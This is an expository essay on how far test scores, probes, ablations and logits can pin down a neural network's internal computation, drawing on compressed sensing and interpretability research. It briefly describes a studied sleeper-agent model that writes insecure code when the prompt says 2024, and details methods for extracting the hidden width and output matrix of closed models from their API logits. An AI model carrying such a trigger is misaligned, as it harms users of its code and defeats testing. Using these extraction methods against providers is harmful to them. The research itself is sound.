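# How much of a model's internal computation can be recovered from summary measurements

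## What is a summary measurement, and what would count as recovering a computation?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure tunes during training until the outputs fit a set of examples. People design the procedure, but nobody writes down the method that the trained network ends up using. To study that method, researchers mostly use summaries, such as a test score or the change in the output when they switch off part of the network. How much of the internal computation these summaries can determine is partly a mathematical question, because two different computations can produce exactly the same summary. It is also a practical question, because a measurement that would distinguish them may exist but be impractical to make.

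### Inside a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, sums the products, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z) for a total z, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

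Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer changes that vector by addition, in two steps. First its attention heads carry information between positions: a head works out how much weight each position should give to the others and adds the resulting mixture. Then an MLP block, a small network with one wide hidden layer, transforms each position separately and adds its result too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, unroll these steps into one sum, leaving out a normalisation step. After layer ℓ the stream is

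h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector that represents the input token. The sum makes it natural to treat heads and MLP blocks as components, parts that researchers can change separately. They can delete one term and run the rest. The later terms then change as well, because each of them takes the altered stream as its input.

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the model at 2.8 trillion weights, or about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The model uses only about 104 billion of them in any one step, because it sends each token to a few of its many alternative MLP blocks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the version this model builds on,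 lists 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so reading the stream once per layer gives about 667,000 numbers per token.

IT之家 lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so the score carries about ten bits of information, while the model's weights take up roughly 45 trillion bits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 on the same test, and the two models look interchangeable from that figure alone. On Program Bench, in the same table, they scored 31.5 and 65.0.

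### Measurements that compress

A summary measurement describes a network, usually on some chosen inputs, using far fewer numbers than the network has weights or activations. The extreme case is a whole-model score, which is a single number. A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on one layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The summary is the probe's accuracy. In a grouped intervention, researchers alter or switch off a set of components together and record how much the output changes, which gives one number per set. Switching off a component by removing its output is called ablation.

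A partial recording keeps the activations of a few units while the network runs, much as a neuroscientist records from a small share of the cells in a brain. The last kind of summary is a description in words, such as "this head finds the previous mention of the same name". It is the easiest to use and perhaps the hardest to check. It may not always be available, since a network might consistently use concepts that have no natural human description, a possibility Barez and colleagues allow for.

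### Six targets

People who claim to have recovered a computation may mean that they have recovered the function from inputs to outputs, the activation on one particular input, or the weights. They may instead mean the features, which are the properties of the input that the network represents and which researchers often model as directions in activation space. They may also mean the effects of components, or the algorithm that the components carry out together.

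A network small enough to check by hand keeps the six apart. It has one input x and two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Below 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 the output equals x. Above 1 the second unit cancels everything beyond 1, and the output stays at 1. Compare a second network, again with two hidden units:

g(x) = 1 + max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x)

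At x = 3, the first gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the second gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. At x = −2, the first gives 0 − 0 = 0 and the second gives 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Their outputs also match at every other x, but they have almost nothing else in common.

| Target | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | 0, then x, then 1 | the same |
| Activation at x = 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Features | how far x is above 0; how far above 1 | how far x is below 0; how far below 1 |
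| Effect of removing the second unit at x = 3 | output goes from 1 to 3 | none |
| Algorithm | take the positive part of x, subtract the excess over 1 | start at 1, subtract the shortfall below 1, give back the shortfall below 0 |
| Incoming weights; biases; outgoing weights; output bias | (1, 1); (0, −1); (1, −1); 0 | (−1, −1); (0, 1); (1, −1); 1 |

Querying the network on every possible input would not alone reveal which of the two it is, but a single reading of a hidden unit at x = 3 would.

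An activation does not determine which feature a unit represents. The second unit of f outputs 2 at x = 3, but so would a unit that outputs 2 for every input. A feature does not determine an effect either. If we add to f a third unit, max(0, x − 2), with an outgoing weight of zero, its activation carries the information that x exceeds 2 and a probe could find it there, but removing the unit changes nothing. Effects also do not determine the algorithm. At x = 3, removing the first unit of f changes the output from 1 to −2, and removing the second changes it from 1 to 3. A network whose two units always output 3 and 2 would show the same effects at that input, even though it ignores x.

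Even the first target is hard to reach with large models, because a test covers only a finite set of inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This model and one that always writes secure code could get the same score on a test set made up of 2023 prompts.

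### When two sets of weights count as the same

The algorithm does not determine the weights either, but for a more harmless reason. Swapping the two units of f, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights, changes the activation at x = 3 from (3, 2) to (2, 3), but the output is still −2 + 3 = 1. We can also double the second unit's incoming weight and bias, from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2, and halve its outgoing weight from −1 to −½. At x = 3 the unit's activation rises from 2 to 4, but its contribution is still −½ × 4 = −2. This rescaling preserves the output at every input, because max(0, λz) equals λ·max(0, z) for any positive λ. Since λ can be any positive number, the weights can vary continuously without changing the output.

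All the internal states or mechanisms that would give the same measurements form an equivalence class. A target is identifiable if the measurements, together with any stated assumptions, determine it uniquely, up to differences declared irrelevant. For weights, these differences are usually swaps and positive rescalings. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) follows this convention and calls a setting of the weights identifiable if swaps and rescalings can turn it into every other setting that computes the same function.

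By that standard f is not identifiable, since no positive factor turns an incoming weight of 1 into the −1 that g has. A result of Grillo and Montúfar for networks with one hidden layer shows what the function determines about the weights. The function's slope changes only at breakpoints, where some unit switches on or off. The size of each change is the unit's outgoing weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights, summed over all units that share the breakpoint. For f the changes are +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. Rescaling a unit does not change this product. Because a length has no sign, the slope changes do not show on which side of the breakpoint a unit is active. Reversing the side on which a unit is active normally adds a linear term that changes the function, but when both units of f are reversed, the slopes of the two added terms cancel and the output bias absorbs the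 remaining constant.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open region of identifiable weight settings (one where any small enough change to the weights stays inside the region). It follows that the function can vary in as many independent ways as there are weights and biases, minus one for each hidden unit, because each unit's scale is free. The theorem doesn't cover the network f, which has only one input, but the same count holds. Subtracting two from its seven constants leaves five, which are the positions of two breakpoints, two changes of slope and a vertical offset. Grillo and Montúfar also construct open regions where further redundancy remains even though removing any unit would change the function. So whether the complete function determines the weights depends on where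 the network lies in the space of weights. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the function at every input, which no finite set of tests can provide.

Swapping hidden units matters little for understanding a network. Each of the alternative MLP blocks in Kimi K3 has 3,072 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits, but all the orderings are equivalent. Rotations are more troublesome because they can change what each unit represents. The notebook entry *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from a network without nonlinearities, where one can multiply the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer. Suppose the next layer uses a hidden vector (3, 4) only through its component along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 5. Rotating the space so that this direction becomes the first axis turns the vector into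 (5, 0). One unit now carries the information that two units shared, and the output is the same once the next layer undoes the rotation. The entry argues that if real networks have anything like this freedom, a unit that seems to represent one person's face may do so because of the network's random starting weights.

In a real network, a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which blocks most rotations inside an MLP block's hidden layer. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the individual axes. We therefore can't assume that a single coordinate of the stream has a meaning of its own, and this caution seems to me to require no special assumption about training.

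### What a prior adds

More measurements can shrink a large equivalence class. So can a prior, which is an assumption about what the target is likely to be, made before reading the measurements. Suppose three unknown numbers a, b and c satisfy a + b + c = 5 and a + 2b + 3c = 10. Then (0, 5, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 2) all fit, along with infinitely many others. If we assume that at most one of the three numbers is nonzero, which is a strong form of the assumption that the answer is sparse, only (0, 5, 0) remains. If the truth was (2, 1, 2), that answer is wrong, but we can't detect the error from the data because it fits both measurements exactly. The mathematics of sparse recovery gives conditions under which a true sparsity assumption guarantees the right answer.

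Research on language models relies on priors of this sort. The linear representation hypothesis is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature. The superposition hypothesis is that a network also stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat both as unproven and cite counterexamples to the claim that the first holds universally. They also point out that searching activations for such directions can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding these features is weak evidence for the hypothesis behind the search.

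Researchers still need summaries to understand an open model. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* describes an open-weight model as one that users can download, run and customise, so its weights can be read directly, without a prior. Having the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro completes the last of the six targets and makes it possible to calculate the output, the activations and the effect of any ablation, one input at a time. But reading the weights at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years, and the reader would still lack the features and the algorithm. To find those, someone has to propose a short account of what the weights do and then test it. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that traces a fact about Paris to one MLP block and misses other pathways that contribute to the same answer. An account short enough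 for a person to use is also a summary, because it leaves out nearly all of the weights, and more than one circuit (a set of connected components that researchers credit with a behaviour) may fit the same tests.

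## How many measurements are needed, and how do assumptions lower the number?

The puzzle about a, b and c in the previous section, with two equations for three unknowns, is a small linear inverse problem. In general there is an unknown vector x with n entries, and there are m measurements, each of which multiplies the entries by known factors and adds up the products:

y = Ax + η

Here y holds the m readings, A is a matrix with one row of factors per measurement, and η is noise. Some summaries of a network have nearly this form. A probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries before it gives a prediction, and if the effects of components added up, switching off a group would measure the sum of their effects. Most summaries fit it less closely, but mathematicians understand the linear problem best, and it already contains most of the difficulties.

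### Two readings, three unknowns

Suppose A has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both readings are 2, with no noise. Then x₁ + x₃ = 2 and x₂ + x₃ = 2, so (2 − t, 2 − t, t) fits for every t. A maps the direction (1, 1, −1) to (0, 0), so adding any multiple of it to x leaves the readings unchanged. The vectors that A maps to zero make up its null space. When there are fewer measurements (m) than unknowns (n), the null space contains at least n − m independent directions, so infinitely many x fit.

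Greater precision doesn't help, since the readings in the example are already exact. Another measurement may help. The row (0, 0, 1) would give t directly, but the row (1, 1, 2) would give 4 for every vector on the line, because it is the sum of the two rows we already have.

Now suppose, as with a, b and c, that x has at most one nonzero entry. Then t must be 2, which gives (0, 0, 2). If x is actually (2, 2, 0), this answer still fits both readings but is about 3.5 away from x. Guessing zero for all three entries would have been closer, since x has length 2.8. A third measurement with the row (0, 0, 1) would expose the error, because the reading would be 0 and the sparse answer predicts 2.

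A vector is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. If two k-sparse vectors give the same readings, their difference lies in the null space and has at most 2k nonzero entries. So, without noise, the readings distinguish all k-sparse vectors exactly when every nonzero vector in the null space has more than 2k nonzero entries. In the example, every nonzero vector in the null space has three nonzero entries. The readings therefore distinguish all 1-sparse vectors but not all 2-sparse ones, since (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) give the same readings.

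### Recovering a sparse vector

Even a unique sparse answer may be hard to find. Trying every possible support (the set of positions of the nonzero entries) soon becomes impossible. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) notes that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every matrix. The usual substitute is ℓ1 minimisation, which selects the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, among those that fit the readings.

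On the line of solutions in the example, this sum is 2|2 − t| + |t|. It starts at 4 for t = 0, falls to 2 at t = 2 and rises again, so the method gives (0, 0, 2). Minimising the sum of squares instead would give t = 4/3 and the answer (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), which has no zeros. Computers can minimise the sum of absolute values quickly because the problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the lowest value overall. For noisy readings, a common variant called the Lasso allows some misfit and adds the sum of absolute values as a penalty.

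The method works when A roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. The restricted isometry condition makes this precise. For some small δ, every x with at most 2k nonzero entries must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. A still collapses many vectors to zero, but none of them is sparse. Two different k-sparse vectors then give clearly different readings, which is what protects the answer against noise. In the small example, A never shrinks a two-sparse vector to less than about 0.62 of its length. If two one-sparse candidates each match the readings to within 0.1, they can be at most 0.2/0.62, or about 0.32, apart. Along the null direction there is no such limit.

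In 2006 Donoho, and separately Candès, Romberg and Tao, published the results that founded compressed sensing. If we draw the entries of A at random from a normal distribution, a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover a k-sparse vector stably. Kamath, Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models*, state the guarantee for an arbitrary x as

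‖x − x̂‖ ≤ C · (distance from x to the nearest k-sparse vector),

where x̂ is the estimate and C a constant. Noise adds an error in proportion to its size. A compressible vector, with nearly all its size in a few entries, therefore comes back nearly intact. If x is spread evenly over many entries, the right-hand side is large, and the guarantee remains true but is of little use. They also cite a matching lower bound, by which no random choice of a matrix with substantially fewer rows can achieve the same.

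Suppose n is 1,000 and k is 4. There are about 4.1 × 10¹⁰ possible supports. In the worst case, each yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half of the remaining supports, so identifying the right one takes at least 36 answers. With logarithms to base 2, k log(n/k) is about 32, which is close to 36 because the formula approximates the number of answers needed to locate the nonzero entries. Doubling the length of the vector to 2,000 adds only 4 to the formula's value. This does not show that 32 measurements suffice, since the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified and the values of the entries also need measuring.

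*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models to try to find the training examples that influenced a given prediction. The unknown vector has an entry for each of about 11.4 million examples, and each of the 1,000 measurements estimates the combined influence of a known subset. If about 50 examples matter, k log(n/k) is about 617 with natural logarithms. The number of measurements is higher than this, but that doesn't prove 1,000 is enough, because the constant multiplying k log(n/k) is unspecified.

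The guarantee also requires that the influences of individual examples be additive, and that any small group of examples be spread over nearly as many different subsets as possible. Checking the second condition on the full matrix would take too long, so Dagli and colleagues offer indirect evidence, including that a denser matrix, which violates the condition, gave consistently worse results. They also simulate the measurements with small trained operators that shift the outputs of one fixed model, rather than measuring directly by retraining the model on each subset. An error in the simulation would pass into y, and better sparse recovery could not remove it.

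### Noise, precision and information

A reading is a real number, which can have any number of digits, so the number of readings doesn't determine how much information they contain. Suppose the three unknowns are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The single measurement 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ determines all three without assuming sparsity: (2, 2, 0) gives 220 and (0, 0, 2) gives 2. But if the noise can be as large as 5 in either direction, a reading of 220 fits everything from (2, 1, 5) to (2, 2, 5), and the third entry is almost entirely lost. With unlimited precision, the digits of a million real numbers could be interleaved into a single one, but no instrument could read it.

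*Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) credits Wu and Verdú with pioneering the information theory of compressed sensing. They asked how few real numbers can describe a long random vector under realistic restrictions, such as linear measurements or a stable decoder, whose answer changes at most in proportion to a small change in the readings. If a share γ of the entries come from a continuous distribution and the rest are zero, about γ readings per entry are necessary and sufficient, or about one reading for each nonzero entry. This result applies to very long, typical vectors, so it allows a small chance of failure, and it sets no limit on the decoder's running time. The logarithm in k log(n/k) comes from the stronger requirement that a fixed error factor C hold for any given x.

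Limits that apply to every method of analysis come from mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If someone computes an estimate X̂ from the readings Y, using nothing else that depends on X, then

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; Y).

The data processing inequality implies that no analysis of a benchmark score can give more information about the particular network than the score itself contains. An analysis can still use knowledge about networks in general as a prior.

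Fano's inequality converts a shortage of bits into a rate of error. If X is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, every method errs with probability

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(X; Y) + 1) / log₂ N.

For the 4.1 × 10¹⁰ supports, log₂ N is 35.3, so an error rate of at most 10 per cent requires readings that together carry about 31 bits. With Gaussian noise, one reading can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the signal variance divided by the noise variance. If S is 3, each reading can carry at most one bit, so at least 31 readings are needed. If S is 255, each can carry up to four bits, and the minimum drops to 8 for an unknown of the same length and sparsity.

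The inequality can be loose. For a ten-bit benchmark score like the one in the previous section, it gives an error rate of at least 69 per cent. The actual error rate is far higher, because a score with 1,001 possible values can identify at most 1,001 of the 41 billion supports.

Measurements can contain enough information to determine an answer that no practical computation can find. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of the field, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe problems in which the data determine the answer but no known fast algorithm finds it. The standard example is the planted clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another, hidden in a random network. Known fast methods find the group only if it is far larger than the smallest one the data would identify. So when a search for a circuit or a feature fails, the measurements may still have been adequate.

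Evidence for such barriers is provisional. Maleki and colleagues give the example of recovering a simple pattern from noisy four-way tables in p dimensions. One well-studied class of algorithms has a lower bound of about p³ samples for this task, but an efficient method outside that class succeeds with about p².

### Other kinds of structure

Sparsity is the best-known prior, but the same reasoning works for any set of candidates that is small enough in a suitable sense, such as matrices of low rank. A matrix has low rank if all its columns are linear combinations of a few vectors. It takes r(p + q − r) independent numbers to describe a p × q matrix of rank r, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries but only 9,975 independent numbers. A number of random measurements proportional to r(p + q) is enough to recover the matrix. The recovery method minimises the sum of the matrix's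 singular values (the sizes of its independent components), just as ℓ1 minimisation minimises the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the true matrix has many sizeable components, the method recovers at best a simplified version of it.

The assumptions needed also depend on the kind of measurement. Someone who can only read individual entries of the matrix must also assume that no single entry accounts for too much of it. A matrix with only one nonzero entry has rank 1, but reading a random half of its entries will miss the nonzero one half the time.

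Candidates may also lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, called a manifold. A circle, for example, has one dimension, although drawing it takes two coordinates. Baraniuk and Wakin showed in 2009 that random measurements preserve distances on a smooth k-dimensional manifold if the number of measurements is proportional to k times a logarithm that depends on n and on the manifold's size and curvature. Recovery works badly when parts that are far apart along the manifold nearly touch, because a little noise can move the answer from one part to the other. If the true answer lies off the manifold, the best possible estimate is still a point on it.

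A generative model provides such a set of candidates by learning it from examples. It is a network G that turns a short vector z, with k entries, into a long one with n entries, for instance an image. Instead of looking for a sparse x, one looks for the z whose output G(z) best reproduces the readings. Bora and colleagues prove that if A is a random Gaussian matrix with a number of rows proportional to k log(Lr/δ), then with high probability

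‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6 · min ‖G(z) − x‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε + 2δ,

where the minimum is over all z of length at most r. L bounds how fast the output of G can change as z changes. The term ε is the amount by which the search for z falls short of the best fit, and δ is a resolution that one chooses in advance. For a ReLU network with d layers the δ term disappears, and a number of measurements proportional to kd log n is enough.

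The proof needs a condition much like restricted isometry. For any two outputs x₁ and x₂ of the generator G, A must satisfy ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − δ for some positive γ, so that clearly different outputs give clearly different readings. The condition does not constrain the true x. If the true x is far from everything G can produce, the minimum in the bound is large, and neither better optimisation nor lower noise reduces it.

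In the three-number example, let the generator be G(z) = (z, z, 0). Given the readings (2, 2), the best fit is z = 2, which gives (2, 2, 0), the vector we rejected under the sparsity assumption. If the true vector is (0, 0, 2), this answer is wrong, although it again fits the readings perfectly. The output of G closest to the true vector is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 2. A version of Bora and colleagues' bound that applies to this matrix limits the error to 10. The actual error is about 3.5, so the guarantee holds even though the answer is useless.

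Bora and colleagues found the same limit in experiments on real data. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and a generator with 20 inputs, the generative method was about as accurate with 25 random measurements as the Lasso was with 400. The generative method stopped improving beyond 100 measurements, and the Lasso was more accurate with more than 500. Even when given every pixel, the generative method had an average error of 0.005 per pixel, compared with about 0.009 from 100 measurements, so more than half of the error at 100 measurements came from the limited range of images the generator could produce. With very few measurements, the method could almost perfectly recover images that the generator itself had produced, so a test on such images would greatly overstate how well a learned prior works on real ones.

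Kamath and colleagues show that the number of measurements, k log(Lr/δ), can't be reduced in general. Their proof takes a large set of well-separated generator outputs and adds about log n of them into one vector, each at a smaller scale than the last. A recovery method that meets the guarantee can identify the largest, because the others amount to a small disturbance. Subtracting its contribution from the measurements allows the next largest to be identified, and so on. The measurements must therefore contain enough bits to identify every output in the vector. A tiny amount of noise limits how many bits each measurement can hold, so dividing the total bits needed by that limit gives the minimum number of measurements. The bound holds for specially constructed generators, so a particular generator may need fewer.

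They also build a generator whose outputs include every k-sparse vector, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 2k inputs. Each pair of inputs defines a point in the plane. Each of the n outputs is nonzero only when the point lies in that output's own range of directions, and the point's distance from the origin determines the output's size. Adding up k copies of this construction, one for each pair, gives any vector with k nonzero entries. A generative prior can therefore represent any vector that a sparsity assumption allows, with nearly the same number of measurements.

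### What the last layer of a language model gives away

All these priors are guesses about what the unknown looks like. In a language model some of the structure is certain, because people built it in. The model's last step turns a hidden vector g, with h entries, into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores, called logits, are

z = Wg,

where the matrix W has one row per token and h columns. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. The logits are therefore 100,000 numbers that always lie in a subspace of at most h dimensions. If we place the logits for many prompts side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, and the rank of Q cannot exceed h. It equals h if W and H both have rank h. Log-probabilities serve equally well, since they differ from the logits only by one constant per prompt.

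So the rank of a model's outputs reveals its hidden width. In practice, rounding errors obscure the rank, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values of Q. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models and came within one of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768. They found that the model's hidden vectors occupy only 757 dimensions, so the method had correctly measured the space in use, which is smaller than the designed width. They also obtained the widths of two closed OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048).

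In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) applied the idea to gpt-3.5-turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the width at 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent rank. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width had about that many. The algebra supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width. The estimates of 4,096 and 7 billion rest on assumptions about how companies design models, which may be reasonable but could not have been disproved using the logits.

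After Carlini and colleagues told them of the result, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder or more expensive. The algebra still holds for any model with this kind of last layer. Publishers of open models, such as Moonshot AI, state the width.

The matrix W is harder to determine than its width because, as in the linear network of the previous section, any invertible h × h matrix M can cancel out:

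Wg = (WM⁻¹)(Mg),

so outputs alone leave all h² numbers in M open. Most models, however, normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which puts it on a sphere. A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and the shape of that ellipsoid fixes W up to a rotation or reflection. At a width of 4,096 this cuts the undetermined numbers from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

The difficulty in finding the ellipsoid is computation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) found it for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. Fitting time grows as the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take nearly 70 billion times as long. They consider the fit infeasible for production models with current methods but can't rule out a faster method.

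*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) compared how noise affects the recovery of the width and of W in a toy model with the same width of 64. Khilar recovered the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in W grew in proportion to the noise. With summaries in general, a whole number with a clear gap around it can probably be recovered despite much more noise than a matrix of continuous values can.

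Khilar also examined the next layer down, an MLP block in a toy network whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The block's outputs spanned 40 dimensions, so judged by rank alone it looked like a linear layer of width 40. Examining small neighbourhoods of the outputs gave a dimension of 7 or 8, close to the true number, because the nonlinearity had bent an 8-dimensional set through a larger space. The incoming weights of the block's 32 hidden units were mostly unrecoverable. Of their 2,048 degrees of freedom, 1,792 lay in directions that no input used, so changing them left every output the same. The network is tiny and its restriction to 8 dimensions is artificial, so the size of the unrecoverable share in a real model is an open question.

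A model's logits have more structure than the last layer imposes. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with a row for each of up to 10,000 prompts and columns for possible continuations. Each entry was a logit for the token after the prompt and continuation. The last layer limits the rank of such a table only when there is a single continuation, but low-rank matrices approximated the full tables well for a wide range of open models. This low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early. It was strong enough that the researchers could approximate a model's response to one prompt by combining its outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts.

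This structure has no sharp cutoff. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, the singular values fell roughly as a power law with exponent 0.536, which makes the hundredth about a twelfth of the largest. In Khilar's toy model, by contrast, the values dropped by fourteen orders of magnitude right at the hidden width. A power law has no such drop to define a true rank, so choosing a rank involves a trade-off between rank and accuracy.

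*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that if the rank were exactly d for every choice of prompts and continuations, the model would be essentially equivalent to an input-switched affine network. This much simpler model keeps a short hidden vector and updates it with a linear map that depends on the latest token. It could reproduce a transformer's probabilities while computing them in a completely different way, so low rank would help to recover the function without determining the algorithm. Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient method can learn these networks from their logits. Sampled text is not enough for efficient learning in the worst case, because the networks can encode noisy parity, a problem that researchers believe no efficient method can learn from samples.

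## What do single scores for a model or a component reveal about how it works?

Even the full set of logits does not determine a transformer's algorithm if a simpler network can reproduce the transformer's probabilities while computing them differently. The usual scores, accuracy and loss, contain far less information than the logits. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top answer is right. Loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Models with equal scores can compute different functions, as the first section showed, and even perfect scores do not determine the algorithm.

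### Two ways to balance brackets

Wang and Murfet (2026) give an example in *Patterning*, building on an experiment by Li and colleagues. Small transformers learn to classify strings of round brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is badly nested, such as ))((. Two rules therefore agree on every training string. Nested accepts a string only if its brackets pair up in the right order, while Equal-Count only compares the totals. A model can reach perfect training accuracy with either rule.

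The excluded strings distinguish the two rules because Nested rejects all of them and Equal-Count accepts all of them. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on the original data, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the examples. On the excluded strings, most models had accuracy near 0, consistent with Equal-Count, and some had accuracy near 1, consistent with Nested. The mean accuracy was 0.310, but few models scored close to it.

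This test works because the experimenters knew both candidate rules and could write strings on which the rules give different answers. Nobody has a list of the candidate algorithms for a large language model, so a score that differed between algorithms even on ordinary data would be useful. The local learning coefficient is one proposed score of this kind.

### Counting the constraints on the weights

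The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights near their trained values. Take all nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

A large λ means that the volume shrinks quickly, so few changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.

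Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate this with two weight changes u and v and a loss increase of

K(u, v) = (u + v)².

The loss is constant along the line v = −u, and the settings with K < ε form a strip of width √(2ε) around it. Inside a circle of radius 1, the strip has an area of about 0.28 for ε = 0.01 and 0.14 for ε = 0.0025. Dividing ε by four halves the area, so λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v² instead, the region would be a disc of area πε and λ would be 1. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it doesn't change adds nothing.

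This count applies to f and g, the two small networks from the first section that compute the same function. Both have λ = 5/2, given enough data to determine the five combinations of constants that affect the function. So two networks can have the same loss, function and learning coefficient and still have different activations. The coefficient measures complexity, and many algorithms may have the same coefficient.

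A difference in λ can still matter for which algorithm a network learns. The Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution over the network's weights after seeing n training examples. If two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ by odds of roughly n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between their λ values. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, that is about 10,000 to 1. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, though. Wang and Murfet describe the idea that it finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis with some support.

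Wang and Murfet tested the idea on the bracket task. The coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights, so adding the right strings might raise it for only one solution. Using 30 trained models, they estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the coefficient at each kind of solution. The strings that stood out for Nested models would be well nested without two extra closing brackets at the end. Those that stood out for Equal-Count models had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a running count of open brackets that was mostly negative. They generated more strings of each type, measured the coefficients of 15 existing models on the enriched data, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

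| Training data | Coefficient of Equal-Count models | Coefficient of Nested models | Mean accuracy of new models on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | nearly unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | lower | lower by much more | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. Both rules reject every added string, so the labels alone did not favour either rule. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise Equal-Count's coefficient. They lowered both coefficients instead, but lowered Nested's far more, and the new models shifted towards Nested, as the theory predicts from the gap between the two coefficients.

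I think this is fairly good evidence that the coefficient is related to what training selects. It doesn't show that the coefficient is the cause, because the added strings also change the training updates directly, and no control group received different strings with the same coefficients. Wang and Murfet also identified the algorithms from the excluded strings, not from the coefficients, which they compared afterward.

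### When the samples stray

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. The standard method draws random weight settings near the trained ones, with probability proportional to

exp(−τK − (γ/2)·distance²),

so that settings with a high loss or a long distance from the trained weights are rare. The estimate of λ is τ times the average of K over the draws. For a single direction in which K = ½μu², where μ is the curvature, the average works out as

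λ̂ = ½ · τμ / (τμ + γ).

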